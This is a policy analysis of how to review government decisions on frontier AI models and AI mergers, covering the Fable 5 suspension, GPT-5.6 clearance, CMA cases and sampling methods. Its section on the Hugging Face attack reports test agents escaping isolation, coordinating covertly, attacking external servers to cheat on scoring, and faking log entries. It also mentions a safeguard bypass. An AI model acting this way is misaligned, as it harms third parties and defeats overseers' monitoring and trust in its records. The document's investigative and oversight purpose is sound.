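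A better test would use hacking problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. A tester would give them to Fable 5, with its original safeguards and the reported bypass, and count how many it solved. If it solved none, the government's main fear was probably unfounded. If it solved most of them, Anthropic's comparison failed to address that fear. CAISI could still run this test if Anthropic has kept the June version, and could do so privately to avoid helping attackers.

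Officials could have asked for at least a rough version of this test in June. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was ready on the day the letter arrived, so an independent check would probably have taken only days. Commerce could have reversed its decision on any of the 18 days. Stopping Fable 5 for a weekend while experts examined an alarming report is much easier to defend than keeping it offline until the end of June.

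### What 18 days offline can reveal

A reviewer could learn almost nothing about the suspension's benefits by counting cyberattacks while it was in force. Without the suspension, if criminals had used Fable 5 in one serious attack a month on average, there would still have been about a 55% chance of no such attack in those 18 days. A quiet June is therefore unsurprising whether or not the suspension prevented attacks. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days before the suspension, which leaves almost no earlier period for comparison.

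The three days from 9 to 12 June are more informative. If anyone had already used the bypass for a real attack, that would greatly strengthen the case for the suspension. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses. Unless it set some records aside, the evidence from those days would have been gone by mid-July, and a reviewer who started in the autumn might have been too late to examine it.

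The costs are easier to find, though the people reporting them often had a stake in the result. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. According to TechSpot, the company claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive. Legion had used the model for three days at most, though it may have made ambitious plans for it. Italian programmers, by comparison, had been able to use ChatGPT for months before their government blocked it. For most of Fable 5's users, the suspension was closer to a delayed launch than to the loss of a tool they relied on, and they could still use Anthropic's older models.

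Investors' losses are a poor guide to the public's losses. If a customer switches to a rival product that works almost as well, Anthropic loses all of that customer's revenue, while the customer loses very little. FutureSearch, which forecast Anthropic's value before and after the controls ended, estimated that roughly half to three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic valuation had reversed. Anthropic's prospectus still warned investors in October that government actions could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

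The greatest public harm was probably to the organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. About 100 of them got it back on 26 June, while others waited longer. A difference-in-differences study could compare how many vulnerabilities the two groups fixed each week, but the gap may have lasted only days for some organisations. The government also chose the first group partly because they defend critical infrastructure, so they may have worked faster anyway. A list of serious vulnerabilities that organisations found just after regaining access would still show what kind of work had been on hold.

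### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When the classifier stops a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

These false alarms probably disrupt users much less than the suspension did. If the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of requests, users lose the equivalent of one day's use of Fable 5 every 200 days. At that rate, it would take almost ten years for them to lose as much use as they did in the 18 days offline. Even at 5%, it would take about a year. Commerce could have avoided most of the disruption by setting a deadline for the repair and leaving Fable 5 online, but then the bypass would have remained open for perhaps two weeks.

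Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because Kessler had named CAISI as the place where Commerce assesses such risks. Both positions could be right, since very strong safeguards may still not be enough for a very dangerous model. CAISI may also have reached its view only after 12 June. Without CAISI's test results and their dates, outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce ignored its own experts or acted before they had finished.

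Mythos 5 came back first. In his letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the main worry was anonymous users, because Anthropic knew who was using it. But then it is hard to see why American defenders lost access to it at all. Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5 and revealed nothing new about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design. Commerce could have exempted approved organisations on 12 June, as it did two weeks later.

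Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls.

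Letting Fable 5 return looks right whichever side is right about the bypass. If the bypass was trivial, there was never much reason to keep the model offline, and if it was serious, Anthropic had since blocked it. The main exception is if Amazon's technique was only one way to exploit a serious weakness, because a classifier trained against that technique might miss others.

### How the government cleared GPT-5.6

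On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's most capable version, to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default.

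The public release came about two weeks later. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that the review went through CAISI and involved the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and Lutnick. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks.

This was a better review process than the one Anthropic went through. Officials raised their concerns before the model's public release, a small group could use it in the meantime, and engineers from both sides apparently talked. The delay was also short. But "many changes" could mean a major repair to the safeguards or a few edits to a document, so a reviewer can't tell from the public record whether two weeks of federal review made GPT-5.6 safer.

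### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, OpenAI started a round of tests of how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure the models' full abilities. It relied on isolation to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

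The isolation failed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the tests were scored so that they could cheat. Many of the agents had tasks impossible to complete honestly.

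The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. It attributed most of the attack to the prototype, though GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

Refusing to clear GPT-5.6, which went on public release only days before the attack, would not have prevented the attack. The tests took place inside OpenAI, and the model mainly responsible was one that nobody had asked the government to clear. The attack is therefore not evidence that the clearance was wrong. A refusal might even have led to more such testing, as OpenAI tried to satisfy the reviewers.

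The attack still provides some evidence about GPT-5.6. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. A customer who runs many GPT-5.6 agents with poor supervision might see something similar on a smaller scale. However, OpenAI concluded that the monitoring it uses for customers would have flagged the attack as unsafe. A fair test would repeat the exercise with GPT-5.6 alone, in a securely isolated copy of the environment, with and without the customer safeguards. This would separate the risk of the released product from the influence of the prototype.

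### What reviewers could have known by 9 July

Officials could not have known about the Hugging Face attack when they cleared GPT-5.6, because it had not happened yet. But there had already been several warnings inside OpenAI. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken over an internal system and shut it down. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents then found another way out.

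These warnings look more obvious now than they did then. A security alarm during a hacking test may seem routine, and OpenAI has written that the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to its incident response leaders. But the discovery on 5 July looked serious even without hindsight, because by then the company knew that its agents had seized control of a system they were only supposed to use.

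The public record does not make clear whether OpenAI told CAISI about any of this before the public release. If it did, a reviewer should ask why the officials did not inquire further. If officials asked about recent security incidents and got an incomplete answer, the fault was mostly OpenAI's. If they never asked, their review had a gap, but it may not have affected the decision on GPT-5.6, since the prototype seems to have been the larger problem.

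### No one had to review the prototype

The June order deals with models that a company plans to release. Its 30-day review period is counted back from the date trusted partners would get access, so it never begins for a model that stays inside the company. A developer could volunteer a model still under development, but nobody outside OpenAI had to examine the prototype or the conditions in which it ran. The scheme did not have to be ready until 1 August.

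This non-intervention came from the people who wrote the order, not the officials who reviewed GPT-5.6. Ofcom was in a similar position to those officials when the law did not let it investigate images made by the standalone Grok service. The White House was concerned about misuse by criminals and foreign governments, and it makes sense to concentrate on release for those risks. But the 12 June letter also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so Commerce was prepared to control who could use a model inside a company. It apparently did not consider what a model might do during testing.

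By the outcome standard, this omission was a mistake only if a review would have helped. Another check of the isolation might well have missed the weakness the agents used, because nobody had known about it. Keeping the tests on hold would have prevented the break-in, at least while the pause lasted, and would have done little harm. If such a break-in is 99 times as bad as a two-week pause in testing, the threshold rule favours a pause whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1%. After 5 July it would have been hard to argue that the chance was lower than that. An outside reviewer who knew about the discovery and had the power to stop the tests would have had good reason to do so.

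A reviewer might not have known in time, because only two days passed between the discovery and the decision to resume. A federal inspector who visited once a quarter would have missed it. For the review to work, OpenAI would have needed to be required to report such incidents within hours, or someone would have needed to be permanently on site.

### Later releases and the missing retrospective

Federal agencies do not appear to have published decisions on any frontier model released later in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the announcement by AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud computing business, does not mention a federal review, though a product announcement would not necessarily mention one. CAISI may have reviewed Fable 5.1 and raised no concerns, or it may not have reviewed it at all. Someone evaluating the decision later would count the first as a clearance and the second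 as a non-intervention, but outsiders cannot tell which happened.

There is also no sign, as of early December 2026, that the Commerce Department's inspector general or the GAO has officially reviewed the June and July decisions. The government had not published the 12 June letter when lawyers analysed it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The closest thing to a retrospective is the work of Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI and studied how the agents behaved. Their work did not cover the government's actions or the earlier warnings.

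### A verdict on each decision

These verdicts are provisional because most of the detailed evidence on Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, and most of the evidence on the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI.

| Decision | Outcome | Reasonableness | Process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping Fable 5 | Probably a wrongful intervention. Unknown: what else the bypass could do | Defensible for a few days, weak for 18 | Poor: few details for the company and no interagency review |
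| Stopping Mythos 5 | Probably a wrongful intervention. Unknown: any risk from particular foreign users | Weak, because the bypass concerned Fable 5 | Poor, for the same reasons |
| Letting both return | Probably right. Unknown: any later misuse that the controls would have prevented | Sound on either account of the bypass | Better: new tests and written conditions, but no published results |
| Clearing GPT-5.6 | Unknown. The Hugging Face attack is not a cost of the release | Defensible on what is public. Unknown: whether officials had heard about the events of 5 July | Fair: staged access and technical talks, but no published reasons |
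| Leaving internal testing unreviewed | Probably a mistake. Unknown: whether a reviewer would have learned of the danger in time | Understandable on 2 June, but not for anyone who knew about 5 July | No published sign that anyone considered it |

The verdict on Fable 5 is the one most likely to change. If CAISI has a test from before 12 June in which the bypass let users do Mythos-level hacking, the suspension was reasonable and may have prevented serious harm. If its first tests came later and found only capabilities that weaker models also had, Commerce took a model away from the public based on a report it had not checked.

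## How can decisions not to act be found and sampled?

The Autopilot and Fable 5 decisions are worth studying, but they can't show how often NHTSA or the Commerce Department makes the wrong decision. People review such decisions because of a death, a lawsuit or a public dispute. They rarely review cases that were closed without publicity, whether or not closing them was a mistake.

Suppose a regulator closes 600 files in a year and 30 of the closures are mistakes, an error rate of 5%. Ten of the mistakes make the news, and so do 5 of the 570 correct closures. Someone who reviews only those 15 files will find that two-thirds were mistakes. If nine of the ten publicized mistakes relied on the company's own data, the reviewer may also blame that reliance, even if it was just as common among the correct closures.

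Merger reviews have the same problem. The UK's contribution to the OECD's *Theories of Harm for Digital Mergers* (2023) describes a growing consensus that authorities had done too little about digital mergers, but it draws partly on Lear's review of four hand-picked clearances.

### Where inaction leaves a trace

A complaint log is usually the easiest place to start, because complaints are recorded before anyone decides what to do about them. One faulty product can lead to hundreds of entries, so a reviewer should group them by problem before counting. Closed files contain more detail, such as what staff asked and what the company answered.

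Referrals should leave two records, one with the sender and one with the recipient. If a hospital inspector passed 40 reports about a scan-reading tool to the device regulator, and the regulator has files on only 25, it probably took no action on the other 15 and did not record that.

Even a well-staffed office may not record its reasons for not acting. In 2015 the US Transportation Department's inspector general audited NHTSA's defects office, which had missed a deadly ignition-switch fault in General Motors cars. That famous failure prompted the audit, but the audit looked at the office's screening more widely. It found that the office did not always document why it had decided against investigating.

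### How the CMA screens deals that nobody notifies

Companies in the UK generally don't have to tell the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) about a merger, so the CMA looks for deals itself. *The Decision to Investigate Mergers in the United Kingdom's Voluntary Regime* (Chisholm and Heideman, 2017), written by two former chairs of the CMA's screening committee, describes the process. At that time, two full-time staff sifted 500 to 1,000 leads a day from news alerts, deal databases and complaints, and typically picked out 15 to 20 for a closer look. The committee met weekly and considered about 50 deals a month. It could open an investigation, drop the deal or ask for more research, and it kept a brief summary of its reasons.

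Companies can also send the committee a briefing paper of up to five pages explaining why they don't plan to notify a deal. If the committee is satisfied, it replies that it has no further questions. According to the CMA (2025), this reply is not final, because the authority can still open a case until four months after the merger has taken place and become public. The authority has no duty to invite comments or publish reasons while it decides whether to investigate, so customers and competitors may never learn that a paper exists or have a chance to correct it.

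The CMA "calls in" few deals for investigation. In the year to March 2026 it reviewed 902 deals, received 217 briefing papers and called in 14 deals, compared with 901 reviewed and 22 called in two years earlier (O'Carroll, 2026, *UK merger control*). The law firm Cooley (2026) links the growing use of briefing papers to the CMA's stated aim of enabling competition as well as enforcing it. The fall from 22 to 14 could mean that fewer deals were harmful, that the papers helped staff rule out harmless ones, or that the committee had become more lenient, or it could be chance. To find out, someone would have to examine a sample of the 888 deals not called in during the latest year.

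The CMA sometimes changes its mind. Over nine years, companies submitted 1,116 briefing papers, and the CMA called in seven deals after saying it had no further questions. That is about one for every 160 papers, but it isn't an error rate because it leaves out every mistake the CMA failed to notice in time. Some of the seven reversals may also have been reasonable responses to new information.

Surveys of businesses and their lawyers come closer to an error rate. Chisholm and Heideman cite two that the OFT published, in 2007 and 2011. They suggested that about 3% and 9% of the completed mergers that the OFT had not investigated would probably have raised competition concerns. If those rates applied to the 888 deals, between 27 and 80 would probably have raised concerns. However, the surveys are old and used different methods, and a deal that raises concerns may turn out to be harmless.

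In 2011/12, 37% of the cases the OFT called in turned out to be outside its jurisdiction. The OFT reviewed its screening in 2012 and then let staff ask companies a few questions before deciding whether to call in a case. By 2015/16, only one called-in case fell outside the CMA's jurisdiction, and the number of called-in cases had dropped from 39 to 13.

This made the screening more efficient, but it may also have let more harmful deals through. Chisholm and Heideman point out that the number of called-in cases raising preliminary concerns stayed about the same, at 8 in 2013/14 and 9 in 2015/16, which is mildly reassuring. But the authority had no count of the harmful deals it had dropped, whereas it could easily count unnecessary investigations because each ended in a published decision.

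### What the CMA decided about five AI partnerships

Between May 2024 and March 2025, the CMA closed five cases involving large technology companies and AI developers, four of them because it found that it had no jurisdiction. "Material influence" in the table means the ability to sway another company's commercial policy, and is the lowest level of control that UK merger law recognises.

| Partnership | Closed | Finding | Reason |
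| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No jurisdiction | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Jurisdiction, but no competition problem | Inflection was a weak competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | No jurisdiction | UK turnover and share of supply were too small; influence left undecided |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No jurisdiction | Alphabet's Google had no material influence |
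| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No jurisdiction | Microsoft had material influence, but had not gained control |

Only the Inflection decision contains a conclusion about competition that a reviewer can check against later events. For the other four, a reviewer should ask whether the CMA was right about its powers, and separately whether the partnership did any harm. If the CMA read the law correctly and harm followed anyway, the fault is in the law.

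The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, but the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) lists the formal launch as 4 March 2025 and the decision as 5 March. The CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) also lists launch and decision dates one day apart. Measuring the CMA's effort by these dates would make it seem to have barely looked at either deal.

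The CMA's full decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), discloses in a footnote that the authority had twice before chosen not to investigate. In 2019, when Microsoft first invested, screening staff saw no need for a case because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. In February 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI, which included another $10 billion investment. The CMA again declined to investigate, reasoning that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreements did not change this. By then it was too late to review how Microsoft had acquired that influence, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained control of OpenAI.

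The 2019 choice may therefore have mattered more than the 2025 decision, but a reviewer who sampled only published decisions would miss it. The choice probably wasn't a mistake by officials. The CMA had jurisdiction only if OpenAI had substantial UK turnover or the two companies had a large combined share of some UK market, and a company with no UK products was unlikely to meet either test.

The 2025 decision is easier to test. The CMA found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI "currently", and gave particular weight to changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. Some of these changes came in January 2025, more than a year after the CMA invited comments. A panel could read the evidence as it stood in December 2024 and judge whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI then. According to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, critics linked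 the closure to political pressure, while the CMA's mergers director said the decision was not a "clean bill of health" on competition. If the panel reached the CMA's conclusion from the evidence alone, the critics' explanation would be less convincing.

The partnership changed again in October 2025, when the companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of a restructured OpenAI and give up its right of first refusal on new computing contracts. The CMA had worried that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models. A reviewer could now record when rival cloud companies and software makers got access, and on what terms, before and after each change. If access widened whenever Microsoft's rights shrank, those rights had probably been limiting competition. The inquiry may have helped even though it didn't end in an order, so the reviewer should also check internal documents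 for signs that it prompted some of the changes.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the companies' combined share of supply was below 25%, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

A similar deal might qualify today. The law firm Davis Polk (2025) describes a newer test, which requires one company to have a UK turnover above £350 million and a share of at least 33% in some market, and the other to have a link to the UK. The two need not compete. Amazon might well meet this test, and the CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon has material influence over Anthropic. The new test would make no difference to Alphabet, because the CMA found that it had no such influence.

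The Alphabet case also shows that screening can miss private agreements. A private side letter, first signed in October 2022, gave Google certain rights to be consulted by Anthropic. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, officials learned of these rights only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry. Staff relying on news alerts and deal databases could hardly have found them.

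In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Microsoft's cloud customers gained wider access to its models. This is evidence against the fear that Amazon or Google would keep the models to themselves. It is weaker evidence about subtler influence, such as influence over whose chips Anthropic designs its models to run on.

**Microsoft and Mistral.** Microsoft's €15 million investment would have become a stake of less than 1%, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024). The CMA also expected Mistral to keep buying most of its computing power elsewhere for most of the agreement, which a reviewer could check against Mistral's bills. In September 2025 the chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, making it even less likely that Microsoft's money gave it much influence.

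In March 2024 Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, but concluded that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, put little pressure on competitors because it had few users and rivals could easily copy its focus on emotional intelligence.

A reviewer could test this by comparing Pi's growth before March 2024 with that of other small chatbots, and by checking whether rivals did copy its features once users wanted them. Pi's later performance isn't a fair test, because losing almost the whole team would have hurt even a strong product. The team's later work at Microsoft is only modest evidence of what it could have done alone. In August 2025 the division led by Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman released a language model it had trained itself, but with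 Microsoft's money and computers.

### A register of decisions and non-decisions

A fair sample requires a complete list, so an authority should create a register entry whenever a complaint, referral, incident report or briefing paper arrives, before anyone judges its importance. The entry would include the date, the product, the choice made, who made it, a one-line reason and the estimated chance of serious harm. If nobody has made a choice within, say, 90 days, the software would mark the entry as a non-decision.

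Officials who expect a review may pad the file with justifications, leave out their doubts, or open pointless inquiries so that nobody can accuse them of doing nothing. Requiring short entries discourages padding. If reviewers sample opened inquiries as well as closed files, they can count the pointless ones as mistakes too. It is harder to stop officials from leaving out their doubts, but the authority could give them less reason to do so by publishing error rates for the whole office instead of for individuals.

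A register also leaves out problems that never reached the authority. A reviewer can estimate how many by comparing it with an independent list, such as one that university researchers have compiled from court cases and news reports. If the register has 600 problems, the researchers' list has 50, and 40 appear on both, then the register seems to capture 80% of problems. The estimated total is:

600 × 50 / 40 = 750

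About 150 problems therefore never reached the register, assuming that being on one list doesn't make a problem more likely to be on the other. But both lists probably over-represent well-known products, so the true number is likely to be higher.

### Reviewing 60 files out of 600

Suppose the authority picks 60 of its 600 closed files at random, and reviewers conclude that 3 of the closures were wrong. The estimated error rate is 3/60, or 5%, which suggests that about 30 of the 600 closures were wrong.

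The usual formula for a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of wrong closures in the sample and *n* is the number of files reviewed. For three wrong closures in 60 files, it gives −0.5% to 10.5%, but an error rate can't be negative. An exact calculation gives roughly 1% to 14%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 60 would contain three or more wrong closures only about 2% of the time, and if it were 14%, the sample would contain three or fewer about 2% of the time.

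The 600 files could therefore include about 6 to 84 mistakes. Even this wide range is enough to reject both an official's claim that the office almost never errs and a critic's claim that a third of its closures are wrong. If the authority repeated the exercise for four years and found 12 mistakes in 240 files, the interval would narrow to about 3% to 9%, but the four-year average could hide a recent decline in standards. For frontier models, an authority may make only a handful of decisions a year, and it should review them all.

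Reviewers won't be able to reach a verdict on some files. If they find 3 mistakes but can't decide about another 10 closures, the error rate in the sample is between 5% and 22%. Reporting only the 5% would count all 10 undecided closures as correct.

At three working days per file, 60 reviews would take 180 days, a little less than a year's work for one person. That is a lot for a screening team of two but manageable for a whole merger regime. Chisholm and Heideman cite a 2011 estimate that the UK saves about £80 million a year by not making companies notify every merger. One reviewer's salary seems a reasonable price for checking what is missed under that policy. Reviewers could save time by spending half a day on each file and examining it fully only if something looks wrong, though they should also fully examine a few of the other files to see what they missed in the quick check.

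### Extra reviews where the stakes are high

If only 60 of the 600 files involve a risk of serious harm, a random sample of 60 will include about 6 of them. That is too few to learn much about the closures that matter most. The authority can instead review half of the high-stakes files and a smaller share of the rest:

| | High-stakes files | Ordinary files | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed | 60 | 540 | 600 |
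| Reviewed | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong closures found | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Files that each reviewed file represents | 2 | 18 | |
| Estimated wrong closures | 12 | 18 | 30 |

Reviewers found mistakes in 7 of 60 files, or 12%, but that overstates the office's overall error rate because they deliberately picked so many high-stakes files. Weighting each file by one divided by its chance of selection corrects for this. A high-stakes file had a one-in-two chance, so it counts as 2, and an ordinary file had a one-in-eighteen chance, so it counts as 18. Adding the weights of the 7 mistaken files gives an estimate of 30 wrong closures out of 600, or 5%.

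The weights make the overall estimate sensitive to a single verdict. It would have been 2% if reviewers had found no mistakes among the ordinary files, and 8% if they had found two. But the authority learns much more about its high-stakes closures, a fifth of which seem to have been wrong. That is usually worth a less stable overall estimate. If a high-stakes mistake does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 12 high-stakes closures that seem to have been wrong account for 97% of the total harm.

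Weighting can also keep the famous failures from skewing the estimate. The authority can review every famous file and give each a weight of 1, since it was certain to be selected. In the first example, 10 of the 15 famous closures were mistakes. Suppose reviewers also take a random 45 of the other 585 files and find 2 mistakes. Each of those 45 files represents 13, so the estimated total is 10 + (2 × 13) = 36 mistakes, or 6% of the 600 files, rather than the two-thirds found among the famous files alone.

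## Who holds the evidence, and who may see it?

A reviewer who has drawn a fair sample of decisions still needs evidence about each one. The authority usually holds only part of that evidence, and the company holds most of the rest.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | What a reviewer can't judge without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision record | The authority | What officials knew and predicted |
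| Test results | The authority, the company or an outside tester | Whether anyone could have seen the risk at the time |
| Usage and incident data | Mostly the company | How often the system did harm, per user or per mile |
| Internal logs | The company | What the system did, and when staff noticed |

### What is lost if nobody keeps it

An official who writes nothing down when making a decision has to explain it later from memory, already knowing how it turned out. Nobody can score the official's forecast either. Test results also lose much of their value without dates. The dates of CAISI's tests of Fable 5, for example, are not public.

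Logs may last only a few weeks. Suppose a company deletes its logs after *r* days, and people take *m* days on average to discover that someone has misused the system. If an undiscovered case is equally likely to come to light on any day, then:

share of cases whose logs are gone by the time of discovery = e^(−*r*/*m*)

Anthropic kept customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days. If *r* is 30 and *m* is 60, the logs are gone in 61% of cases. Keeping them for 180 days would reduce that to 5% but would also expose users' private conversations for longer. Under a narrower rule, the authority would tell the company, on the day the authority makes its decision, to preserve the logs from the surrounding weeks.

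The model itself is also evidence. Wijk and colleagues could not query the prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI said that even its own researchers did not have access to it. They could read records of what the prototype had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same under different instructions.

The AI system under investigation may also have tampered with the logs. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the agent ran another. The fakes they found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Missing times are a serious problem when working out what a company could have known by a particular day.

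### The US government stops publishing

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports, after it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, named national cyber director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The pause was to last while agencies carried out the president's 2 June order, and CAISI would keep testing models for the government. The news broke on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5. Because of the pause, the public has learned CAISI's opinion of that model's safeguards only from Anthropic.

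The June order also classified the government's tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to fall under the review scheme, and Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. The order does not classify the review framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But in August the White House decided to show the framework only to participating companies, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling", as quoted in Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

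According to leaked details in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would take part in each review. The logs could greatly help a later reviewer. Involving several agencies could make the decision record harder to assemble, because each office may keep only its own part.

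Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the US government's AI evaluation framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The government's first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of it was blacked out. On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, despite a September agreement in the case reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

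The government did have to provide an index of those 30 records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index lists a draft executive order and the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The other 28 records, dated from 25 June to 17 September, are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. Officials were therefore approving early users more than a month before the framework was finished. The index doesn't describe any of the 30 records as a test result or a reason for clearing a model, but Protect Democracy had not asked for those.

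### Is the secrecy justified?

The government argues that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists. The second point is strong, because a thief who knew which organisations had early access to a powerful model would know whose computers to attack. Criminals could also use detailed test results to find out which model is best at a particular kind of hacking. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well on them.

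In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid them. This is a good argument for publishing tests of models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves, but a weaker one for publishing tests of unreleased models.

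Others object to secret rules more than to secret test results. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without oversight from Congress or the public. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer told Marcus that secrecy invites both corruption and avoidable mistakes. In *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for the framework's release.

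The critics are right about the rules, because a description of who decides, what they must consider and how a company can respond would give a hacker very little. The government says it can't separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That is hard to believe of a whole framework, though outsiders can't check. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by early November.

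CAISI was still not publishing in November. The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cited two former officials who said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope this will bring the centre more money than its current $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. But testers who report to the people making release decisions may feel pressure to support those decisions. A reviewer should therefore look for the original, dated results rather than rely on a summary written after the decision.

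### Six days at OpenAI

Some of the best evidence has come from companies that chose to let outsiders investigate. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigate the Hugging Face attack. They agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether the agents hid their actions. OpenAI had asked for the question about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The visit was supposed to last two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

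OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, but did not pay them. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves, so they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This is a good check for accidental gaps but is less useful against deliberate concealment, since OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

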